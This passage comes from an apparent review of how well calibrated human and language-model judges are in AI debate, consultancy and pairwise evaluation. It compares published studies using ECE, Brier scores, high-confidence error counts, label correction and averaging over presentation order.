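Pooling turns also gives long debates more weight in the diagram than short ones, and debates tend to run long when the judge is undecided. GPT-4 debate had the lowest ECE over all turns, which the researchers attribute to the many probabilities between 50% and 60%. A judge who has learned nothing and answers 50% is almost automatically calibrated, so a low pooled ECE may only mean that the judge went many turns without useful evidence.

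### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about the same kind of story but replaced the human debaters with language models optimised for persuasiveness. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. This time, judges of debates were underconfident. In debates where the judge only read a finished transcript, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, although judges had been less than 75% confident in each one.

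The response scale probably contributed to the underconfidence. Judges could report only 5% to 95%, so a judge who was certain and right still appeared underconfident by 5 points. The scale also excluded the most extreme answers, where the New York judges did worst. The two groups also differed in that Khan and colleagues' judges got no feedback after their initial training and judged models instead of people. The two studies therefore can't show whether people are naturally overconfident or underconfident when they judge debates.

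Khan and colleagues conclude from lower Brier scores that judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge who always reported 88% and was right 88% of the time would score 0.106, while one who always reported 78% with matching accuracy would score 0.172. Debate would therefore have had the lower score even if judges were equally well calibrated under both methods.

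### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges of the science fiction stories had little reason to prefer either answer in advance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead tested claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, and collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o as the advocate. Before and after hearing the arguments, judges decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

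Their Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. To separate out the effect of accuracy, the last two columns below give the Brier score of a judge who always reported the group's accuracy as a probability, and how much worse the real judges did.

| Stage | Accuracy | Brier score | Always reporting the accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
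| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

The excess is approximately reliability minus resolution, so it rises with miscalibration and falls with discrimination. Slightly more than half of the improvement with debate came from higher accuracy. Accuracy barely changed with consultancy and explained almost none of the deterioration, which came mainly from people's confidence becoming less appropriate. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points with consultancy and by about 10 with debate. Judges were still overconfident under both methods, most of all when their confidence was above 80%.

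The comparison between consultancies and debates is confounded. Judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The initial Brier scores were similar, so the selected judges weren't noticeably better calibrated at the start. But they had more practice by the time of the debates, and may have been better at weighing arguments.

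In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each person took part in only one session, which rules out practice effects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror molecules. Among 80 people who heard a consultant, mean confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Among 92 who read a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy from 41% to 58%. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 6 to 25 points with consultancy and narrowed from 17 to 10 with debate.

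Calculating these gaps requires treating the ratings as probabilities, but the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so someone who was guessing might reasonably have answered 0. If 0 means a coin toss and 100 means certainty, a rating of 73 corresponds to a probability of about 87%. The gaps are then larger, but they still widen with consultancy and narrow with debate.

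Verdicts given with high confidence were more often correct. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who read a debate on the question they later answered, and found an accuracy of 61% overall and 75% among verdicts with a confidence rating of 85 or higher. Read as probabilities, these high ratings were still at least 10 points too high. Judges who talked in groups after the debate became slightly more overconfident, as their confidence rose from 66 to 71 while their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

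### Model judges and induced beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used language models weaker than the debater as judges. Some received no instructions about what to believe, while others were prompted with a true or false general belief about the topic. The table gives mean confidence and accuracy after the debate, averaged over both orders of the arguments.

| Judge | No belief given | True belief | False belief |
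|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85, 79% | 82, 93% | 80, 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87, 90% | 80, 99% | 75, 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90, 85% | 88, 95% | 84, 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97, 96% | 96, 100% | 87, 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95, 91% | 94, 100% | 88, 20% |

Without an induced belief, overall confidence was within six points of accuracy for all five models. With an induced false belief, accuracy fell sharply but confidence fell only slightly. A model that looks calibrated on ordinary questions may therefore be badly overconfident on questions where it starts with a false belief.

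Judges' confidence largely followed the induced belief. In experiments with panels of models, the AUROC of confidence after the debate was 0.83–0.89 for judges with a true belief and 0.10–0.37 for judges with a false one. Judges with a false belief therefore tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones. In a regression, agreeing with the induced belief added 10 points to a judge's confidence, while being correct added 3.5. The model may have been partly following its prompt, which told it to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave good enough reasons.

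### A judge trained on human verdicts

The training method in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* required a model judge whose probabilities could serve as a reward. Unmodified GPT-4-Turbo was unsuitable because the probabilities it wrote when prompted were overconfident, and its token probabilities for the debaters' names clustered near 0 and 1. It also judged the consultant correct in 72% of consultancies, although the consultant was correct in only half of them.

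The researchers fine-tuned the judge model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two story experiments. They trained it to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence for each transcript rather than the correct answer, and about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate, and its reliability curve lay closer to the diagonal for both debate and consultancy.

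They trained the judge to write its confidence as a number, but got the best calibration from the token probabilities of the two debaters' names. This may be because fine-tuning on human verdicts trains the model to match the probability of each name to how often people chose that debater. If people chose debater A in 70% of similar transcripts, the best probability for A's name is 0.7. The written number instead imitates the confidence that people stated, including their overconfidence and preference for round numbers. Either way, the model learns to predict human judges, so its probabilities can be calibrated for correctness only to the extent that people's verdicts are a good guide to the truth.

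Calibration on these transcripts also didn't guarantee calibration on new ones. The judge had learned from consultants that were people or strong models. When it read speeches by a much smaller Llama model, before that model was trained, it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time. This consultant was also right in half the cases. After training made the consultant more persuasive, the judge sided with it about 50% of the time.

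### Confidence as a training reward

During training, the debater wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate continued from both, which produced four transcripts after two turns. The reward for a final speech was the judge's confidence in the debater's side after that speech. The reward for an opening speech was the average of this confidence over the two transcripts that contained it.

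The training method, a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, learns from pairs of speeches. For speeches with rewards $C_1$ and $C_2$, it trains the debater to prefer the first with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(\gamma(C_1-C_2)\bigr),$$

with $\gamma=7$ for debate. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 0.80, a clear but not absolute preference. A judge whose probabilities cluster at the extremes loses this gradation. If it gives both speeches nearly full confidence, such as 0.99 and 0.98, the target is 0.52 and the debater learns almost nothing from the pair.

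The researchers also tried using the logarithm or the log-odds of the confidence. Debaters trained on the plain confidence won 58–59% of debates against those trained on these alternatives. All three methods beat ordinary training, which is based only on which speech scored higher. After the full training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on the debaters' transcripts, although the reward never used the correct answers.

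### Averaging over the side defended

The same experiments include two averages that resemble symmetrisation but change more than the order of presentation. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads one consultancy for answer A and a separate one for answer B, and the two probabilities for A are averaged:

$$\bar p(A)=\tfrac12\bigl[P(A\mid\text{consultant defends }A)+P(A\mid\text{consultant defends }B)\bigr].$$

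Suppose the judge gives A 0.85 after a speech for A, and gives B 0.65 after a speech for B. The two probabilities for A are 0.85 and 0.35, and their average is 0.60. If the judge leans towards whoever is speaking, averaging reduces that bias. But the judge read different arguments each time, and both may have contained good evidence, so the gap of 0.5 isn't a measure of bias. It would be if the judge had read the same text twice with only the order changed. Averaging calibrated readings also causes underconfidence, which could be larger here because each speech may add evidence that the other lacks.

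The judge was right 72% of the time with ensembled consultancy, compared with 68% with a single consultancy. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge saw both sets of speeches together, and to 77% with full debate. Averaging therefore gave some of the benefit of hearing both sides, but less than direct comparison did.

The other average ranks debaters. Two models debate a question, then swap sides and debate it again with new speeches. If the judge gives model X's side 0.8 when X defends A and 0.4 when X defends B, the average is 0.6 and X wins. Averaging compensates for one answer being easier to defend. The result measures how persuasive X is, not how likely either answer is to be correct, so a reliability diagram comparing it with the answer key would be meaningless.

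### Reversing the transcript

Khan et al. and Carro et al. showed their model judges the same speeches in both orders. The order had a large effect on some judges' accuracy. With no induced belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 68% to 27%, while its mean confidence stayed above 93. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with induced beliefs, showed no significant order effect.

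Carro and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two presentation orders, not the judge's probabilities for each answer. Their results therefore show how much position bias there was, but not whether averaging the probabilities would have improved calibration.

Experiments with human judges usually randomise which answer or debater comes first, so that a preference for one position does not systematically help the correct side. But each probability still contains the bias. Checking for opposite errors in the two positions requires a separate reliability diagram for each position, and the samples are small for that. With 154 debates split evenly and an accuracy of 84%, the difference in accuracy between the two halves has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected.

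Averaging over presentation order is also harder with people than with models, because a person would remember the debate on a second reading, while a model can read the second transcript with no memory of the first. Researchers could give each order to a different person and average the two probabilities, but the result would mix the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between judges.

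## Calibration of language-model judges that see one order

Researchers can test a model judge on thousands of comparisons with known answers, far more than the few hundred debates available for human judges. Li and colleagues tested JEV, fourteen other language models and two reward models, which only score answers. The tests included 1,500 RewardBench pairs, 350 JudgeBench pairs and 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark of factual errors. The judge reads HaluEval answers one at a time, each with a question and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the answer.

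Each language model had to return a verdict and a probability for every allowed label, with no explanation. For pairs, the labels were A and B, and ties were not allowed. JEV returns label probabilities directly, while the other fourteen models wrote theirs as numbers, so a difference between JEV and the rest could come from the model or from how the probabilities were obtained. Most of the reasoning models ran at low effort. Each judge first read every pair once, with the two items in random order. For that reading, the table below gives ECE with ten bins and the number of errors among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9.

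| Judge | RewardBench ECE | Errors at 0.9+ | JudgeBench ECE | Errors at 0.9+ | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 33 of 1,178 | 0.02 | 5 of 226 | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 46 of 1,306 | 0.02 | 6 of 299 | 93.1% |
| JEV | 0.01 | 24 of 1,155 | 0.03 | 9 of 138 | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 42 of 1,296 | 0.04 | 8 of 292 | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 49 of 1,326 | 0.04 | 9 of 315 | 93.1% |
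| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.04 | 11 of 986 | 0.05 | 2 of 160 | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.02 | 19 of 1,012 | 0.06 | 5 of 178 | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.02 | 18 of 905 | 0.07 | 11 of 120 | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | 46 of 1,404 | 0.07 | 30 of 297 | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.07 | 62 of 759 | 0.08 | 23 of 101 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.04 | 20 of 1,079 | 0.10 | 35 of 182 | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.06 | 23 of 581 | 0.14 | 4 of 28 | 64.0% |
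| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 72 of 1,200 | 0.14 | 36 of 162 | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.04 | 108 of 1,384 | 0.14 | 53 of 274 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 83 of 1,379 | 0.14 | 55 of 292 | 76.0% |

The accuracy column counts failed outputs as errors, and the other columns exclude them. This matters most for Qwen3.6, which was right on 87.5% of the JudgeBench pairs where it returned a valid answer.

### Which differences exceed the noise

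Li and colleagues don't specify whether their bins have equal widths or equal counts, so the noise floor is approximate. With ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1, a pairwise judge uses only the five above 0.5. Suppose its verdicts at 0.9 and above have an average confidence of 0.97, and the rest are spread evenly over the four bins between 0.5 and 0.9. The floor on JudgeBench is then about 0.02 for GPT-6 Astra and the two Gemini models, 0.03 for JEV and 0.04 for GPT-4.1 mini. It is higher for JEV and GPT-4.1 mini because fewer of their verdicts are nearly certain. Equal-count bins would raise the floor by 0.01 or 0.02.

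GPT-6 Astra's 0.02 and JEV's 0.03 are therefore about what perfectly calibrated judges would score. If Gemini 3.1 Pro were perfectly calibrated, it would rarely score above about 0.04 by chance, so its 0.07 reflects real miscalibration, as do the four scores of 0.14. GPT-OSS also scores 0.07, but its floor is higher, so the evidence that it is miscalibrated is weaker. The scores from 0.04 to 0.06 are too close to the floor to support much of a conclusion about those judges.

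On RewardBench the floor is about 0.01, and JEV, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score about that. Scores of 0.03 and above exceed the floor, but most are still small. Good calibration on RewardBench doesn't always carry over to harder pairs, where Gemini 3 Flash's score rises from 0.02 to 0.14.

JEV and GPT-6 Astra show no detectable miscalibration on JudgeBench, but JEV's accuracy is 14.6 points lower and its confidence is worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.745 against 0.907 for GPT-6 Astra. Both differences affect the Brier score, which is 0.297 for JEV and 0.095 for GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues add up the squared errors for both labels, so these scores are double the usual two-answer score.

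### Errors at high confidence

The error rate among verdicts with a probability of 0.9 or higher tests for overconfidence without depending on bins. If a judge is calibrated, at most 10% of those verdicts should be wrong, apart from chance variation. Every judge passes on RewardBench, where Qwen3 32B has the highest error rate, 8.2%.

Several judges are overconfident on JudgeBench. Gemini 3 Flash made 55 errors in 292 confident verdicts, where a calibrated judge would average at most 29, with a standard deviation of about 5. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 also exceed their limits by far more than chance would explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 30 errors in 297, which is right at the limit and would be acceptable if all those verdicts had a confidence of exactly 0.9, but its ECE implies that many were much higher.

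Two judges can have the same ECE but be miscalibrated at different confidence levels. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both have an ECE of 0.14. GPT-4.1 mini gave only 28 verdicts at 0.9 or above, and these can account for at most 0.01 of its ECE, so nearly all its miscalibration is at lower confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, verdicts at 0.9 or above account for at least half of the ECE. A user who accepts only such verdicts would be harmed much more by Gemini 3 Flash's miscalibration, but would have very few to accept from GPT-4.1 mini.

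Li and colleagues also report the share of each judge's errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or higher. On JudgeBench it is 12% for JEV, 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sending every JEV verdict below 0.9 to a better judge would therefore catch 88% of JEV's errors, but would require rechecking 212 of the 350 pairs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same rule would require rechecking only about 50 pairs but would miss 68% of the errors.

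### Faulty labels

On HaluEval, ECE ranges from 0.05 to 0.14, and with 3,000 answers the noise floor is below 0.01 for most judges. GPT-6 Astra has an ECE of 0.10, worse than JEV's 0.07, and 296 of its 2,883 confident verdicts count as errors. The noise floor accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the labels.

Wrong labels make a good judge look overconfident. If a fraction $e$ of labels is wrong, independently of the judge's own mistakes, a judge with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

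$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1).$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a calibrated judge that reports 0.99 appears to be right 89.2% of the time, a gap of almost 0.10, while one that reports 0.6 appears to be right 58% of the time, a gap of 0.02. Wrong labels therefore increase measured calibration error most for the most confident judges, even when their confidence is justified.

To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues took 240 HaluEval answers and had a team member recheck every answer where JEV or GPT-6 Astra contradicted the label, plus six where both agreed with it. The team member saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts. A language model then made a second pass, and one of the paper's authors settled the cases where the two differed. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 answers, and the human decision agreed with the judges on 24 of those. In total, Li and colleagues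 replaced 28 of the 240 labels.

| Labels | Judge | Accuracy | Brier score (both labels) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | JEV | 87.5% | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| Original | GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| Corrected | JEV | 95.8% | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Corrected | GPT-6 Astra | 98.3% | 0.032 | 0.010 |

The two halves of the table use the same judge probabilities, but changing the labels reversed the ranking on every measure. The corrected ECEs are no higher than a calibrated judge would get from 240 answers, so we can't use them to rank the two judges. The corrected Brier scores favour GPT-6 Astra, but they are based on ten remaining errors for JEV and four for GPT-6 Astra.

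The correction probably makes both judges look better than they are, because the recheck would almost certainly have missed any wrong label that both judges agreed with. Of the labels both judges agreed with, the six that were checked were all correct, but six is too few to rule out an error rate of 10% or more in the rest.

JudgeBench's labels look much cleaner. JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 69 of its pairs, and the human decision favoured GPT-6 Astra on 57, JEV on one and neither on 11. Among the 15 pairs that both judges got wrong, only one label was clearly mistaken, although ten pairs had no clear answer. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the large calibration errors on JudgeBench.

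### Material that misleads the judge

Calibration also depends on the kind of wrong answer the judge has to detect. RM-Bench presents the same correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Li and colleagues ran 500 of its prompts in every combination of styles, giving 3,000 verdicts per judge in each row. They also asked judges whether each of 200 general responses contained a false claim, without supplying any evidence.

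| Material | Judge | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer plainer | JEV | 0.882 | 89.4% | −0.01 |
| Same style | JEV | 0.871 | 85.4% | +0.02 |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | JEV | 0.847 | 76.6% | +0.08 |
| Wrong answer plainer | GPT-6 Astra | 0.946 | 90.3% | +0.04 |
| Same style | GPT-6 Astra | 0.946 | 91.8% | +0.03 |
| Wrong answer more elaborate | GPT-6 Astra | 0.947 | 90.1% | +0.05 |
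| No evidence supplied | JEV | 0.91 | 53.5% | +0.38 |
| No evidence supplied | GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 56.0% | +0.40 |

The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy is a lower bound on ECE. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, JEV's accuracy fell by 9 points compared with pairs in the same style, but its confidence fell by only 2. On responses without evidence, both judges were close to guessing, yet their average confidence was above 0.9. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would have separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A low ECE on RewardBench does not rule out either failure.

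### An overconfidence study and its alternative to ECE

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) report much larger calibration errors in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked 14 models to choose between the two answers in each of 350 JudgeBench pairs and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o, which was right on 49.7% of pairs, had an ECE of 0.39.

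Some of the accuracies are hard to interpret because they are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 27%. Tian and colleagues don't explain these figures, but counting failed or inconsistent outputs as wrong could produce them. If the scoring rule lowered accuracy this way, it also raised ECE.

Two models appear in both studies, and their results show that a model's ECE on the same benchmark can double from one setup to another. For GPT-4.1, Tian and colleagues found an accuracy of 63.1% and an ECE of 0.26, while Li and colleagues found 71.7% and 0.14. For GPT-4.1 mini, Tian and colleagues found 55.7% and 0.33, and Li and colleagues found 64.0% and 0.14. Tian and colleagues asked the model for one confidence rating, while Li and colleagues asked for probabilities for both answers that add up to 1. A model may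 give the answer it rejects more weight when it has to state a probability for that answer, though neither study tested this.

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE is the wrong summary for people who filter verdicts by confidence. Such users accept the verdicts at the top of the scale and discard those at the bottom, whereas ECE averages over the whole range. Their alternative, the *TH-Score*, uses only verdicts rated above 90 or below 10:

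$$\text{TH} = \bigl(e^{\,a-0.5}-1\bigr)\times c,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts and $c$ is the percentage of all verdicts that they make up. It is positive if they are right more than half the time, and it grows with both accuracy and coverage.

The complaint about ECE is fair, as the contrast between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash illustrates, but the TH-Score doesn't measure calibration because it never compares confidence with accuracy. A judge that rates every verdict 95 gets 57 if it is right 95% of the time and 65 if it is always right, although it is calibrated only in the first case. A calibrated judge whose ratings all lie between 50 and 90 gets zero. The lower band also makes little sense for a judge choosing between two answers, which should never give its preferred answer less than 50%.

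The published scores are also about half what the formula gives (7.55 instead of 15.1 for GPT-4.1), and two tables in the paper give different scores for five models. The accuracy and coverage behind the score are more informative. For GPT-4.1, the verdicts in the two bands made up 38% of the total and were 83% accurate. Li and colleagues found 78% accuracy on the 46% of GPT-4.1's verdicts at 0.9 or above, so the two studies' results for its confident verdicts are fairly close despite the large difference in ECE.

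Tian and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by giving one model the verdicts, ratings and explanations of several others and asking it to decide. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. Since ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, the model's confidence probably rose too, which suggests that calibration improved because of better verdicts rather than lower confidence. With GPT-4o in the same role, accuracy stayed at 49.7% and ECE rose to 0.44.

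### Written probabilities, token probabilities and probes

Tian and colleagues measured three kinds of confidence on the same pairs: the written rating, the token probability of the verdict, and the agreement among ten runs. ECE is available for all three measures for eight judges.

| Judge | Written | Token | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
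| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Written ratings were best calibrated for six of the eight judges. Accuracy was similar across the three methods for most judges, so the differences in calibration come mainly from the level of confidence. Assuming GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.90 in written ratings and 0.98 by token probability. The written ratings were still far too high.

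*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports the same ranking for GPT-5. Over 490 pairs, the average error per bin was 0.12 when the judge wrote down the probability that A was better, and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average gives five equal-width bins the same weight, whereas ECE weights each bin by the number of verdicts it holds. For written probabilities, the error was 0.12 in the top bin and 0.05 in the bottom one, so the three middle bins must average about 0.14. If most verdicts were near the ends of the scale, ECE would be below 0.12. The difference could be larger for token probabilities because they often cluster near 0 and 1, which would leave a few verdicts in the middle bins to determine three-fifths of the average. The comparison supports written probabilities, but the ratio of 0.27 to 0.12 is not a reliable measure of their advantage.

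In other work, the token probabilities of the debate judge fine-tuned on human verdicts were better calibrated than the probabilities it wrote out, but the models Tian and colleagues tested had no such training.

Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a judge's verdict is correct. They let each judge write out its reasoning and verdict, took its internal activations at the last token and fitted a linear function to them by minimising the Brier score. The training pairs came from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 comparisons labelled by human preference or by checking the answer. They tested the probe on two benchmarks not used in training. The table shows ECE for four of their eight judges. J1 Llama 8B is a version of Llama fine-tuned for judging.

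| Judge | JudgeBench, written | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, written | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.019 | 0.192 |

For all eight judges, the probe had a lower ECE than written confidence on JudgeBench and a higher one on RewardBench, though for GPT-OSS the difference on JudgeBench is negligible. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probe's caution. Its confidence stays too low when the pairs become easier. Judges are right more often on RewardBench, which is easier, so their high written confidence happens to fit. A judge that always wrote 0.9 would have an ECE of zero on a benchmark where it was right 90% of the time and 0.25 on one where it was right 65% of the time, even though its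 confidence would not distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones on either.

This result doesn't show whether token probabilities are better than written ones, because the study had no token-probability baseline. The comparison between the probe and written confidence is also uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled verdicts and written confidence required none. For a user with no labelled data, written probabilities are the better choice for most of the judges tested. With labelled data, a probe or fine-tuned token probabilities may do better, at least on pairs about as difficult as those in the training set.

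JEV can treat a comparison as a choice between two labels or as a yes-or-no question. On 48 examples, Li and colleagues found that the probability of the same answer differed by 0.055 on average between the two formats, and one verdict changed. When they asked both "is it A?" and "is it B?", the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.045 on average. A confidence threshold chosen with one format may therefore not suit the other.

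### Matching the share of people who prefer an answer

Many comparisons have no correct answer, and people disagree about which answer they prefer. For these cases, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets a different target, in which the judge's probability for an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A, the judge should ideally give A a probability of 0.7.

This differs from the majority label that Jung and colleagues use. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge with access to everyone's preferences should report a probability of 1 for A under the majority label, but 0.7 if the label is the vote of one randomly chosen person. A judge that is well calibrated for individual votes will therefore look underconfident when scored against majority labels, and the opposite mismatch will make a judge look overconfident.

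Individual votes are enough to train a judge towards the share. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who prefer A, $p$ the judge's probability for A, and $Y$ one person's vote, equal to 1 for A and 0 for B. The expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(p-Y)^2\bigr] = (p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi),$$

which is smallest when $p=\pi$. The second term is disagreement among people, which no judge can remove. At a share of 0.7 it is 0.21, so a Brier score of 0.21 on such pairs would be perfect.

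Checking whether a judge's probability matches A's share of the votes on each pair is harder than checking ordinary calibration, which is a weaker requirement. Suppose a judge reports a probability of 0.7 for A on two equally common kinds of pair, one where A's share is 0.5 and one where it is 0.9. A gets 70% of the votes overall, so ECE is zero, but the judge's probability differs from the share by 0.2 on every pair. Detecting this requires a fairly large number of votes on each pair. With ten votes and a true share of 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of 0.145.

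A judge that matched the share on every pair would also give the same probability in both orders, because the share does not depend on where the judge's prompt places each answer.

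## Experiments that judge every pair in both orders

Few judges give a pair exactly the same probability in both orders, and some researchers average the two as a routine cleaning step. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do so before ranking machine-written texts from pairwise comparisons. Averaging ensures that an answer gets the same probability in either position, but it would do so even for a judge that guessed, so this consistency is not evidence of calibration. Testing how averaging affects calibration requires correctness labels and both the one-order and averaged probabilities for the same pairs.

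### Four overconfident judges

Badshah and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. The correct answer in each pair was the one people had preferred. The judges answered without written reasoning, and the probabilities are token probabilities. For the one-order results, each pair was shown in a random order. The table gives ECE with ten equal-width bins. "Written" refers to the confidence that the judge stated as a number when shown the pair in one order.

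| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy, one order → averaged | ECE, one order | ECE, voting | ECE, averaged | ECE, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.731 → 0.738 | 0.239 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 0.757 → 0.807 | 0.210 | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chatbot Arena | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 0.752 → 0.766 | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.174 | 0.114 |
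| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 0.850 → 0.874 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chatbot Arena | 0.779 → 0.790 | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 0.881 → 0.894 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chatbot Arena | 0.781 → 0.792 | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.151 | 0.201 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 0.755 → 0.767 | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.145 | 0.096 |
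| Llama-3.1-70B | RewardBench | 0.866 → 0.880 | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chatbot Arena | 0.802 → 0.810 | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.073 |

The judges were badly overconfident when their probabilities came from a single order. Qwen2.5-7B gave 91% of its MT-Bench verdicts a probability of at least 0.9, and a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. Averaging over both orders lowered ECE in all twelve rows, by 0.026 to 0.106. The judges were still far from calibrated, with ECE well above the 0.01 or so that sampling noise would give a calibrated judge on this many pairs.

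ECE can fall because accuracy rises or because confidence drops. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-7B's mean confidence on RewardBench was 0.967 in one order (accuracy of 0.757 plus ECE of 0.210) and 0.911 after averaging over both orders (0.807 plus 0.104). Higher accuracy accounts for 0.050 of the fall in ECE and lower confidence for 0.056. This row has by far the largest gain in accuracy. Across all twelve rows, ECE falls by 0.052 on average, and higher accuracy accounts for 0.015 of that.

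The assumption probably fails after averaging, however, and the voting column helps to show why. Voting gives a confidence of 1 to pairs with the same verdict in both orders and 0.5 to flips. Let $f$ be the flip rate, $A$ the accuracy after averaging and $g$ the gain in accuracy over one order. If the averaged verdict is right on at least half the flips, then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{vote}} = 1 - A - \frac f2 + 2g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 2\,(1 - A - \text{ECE}_{\text{vote}} + 2g).$$

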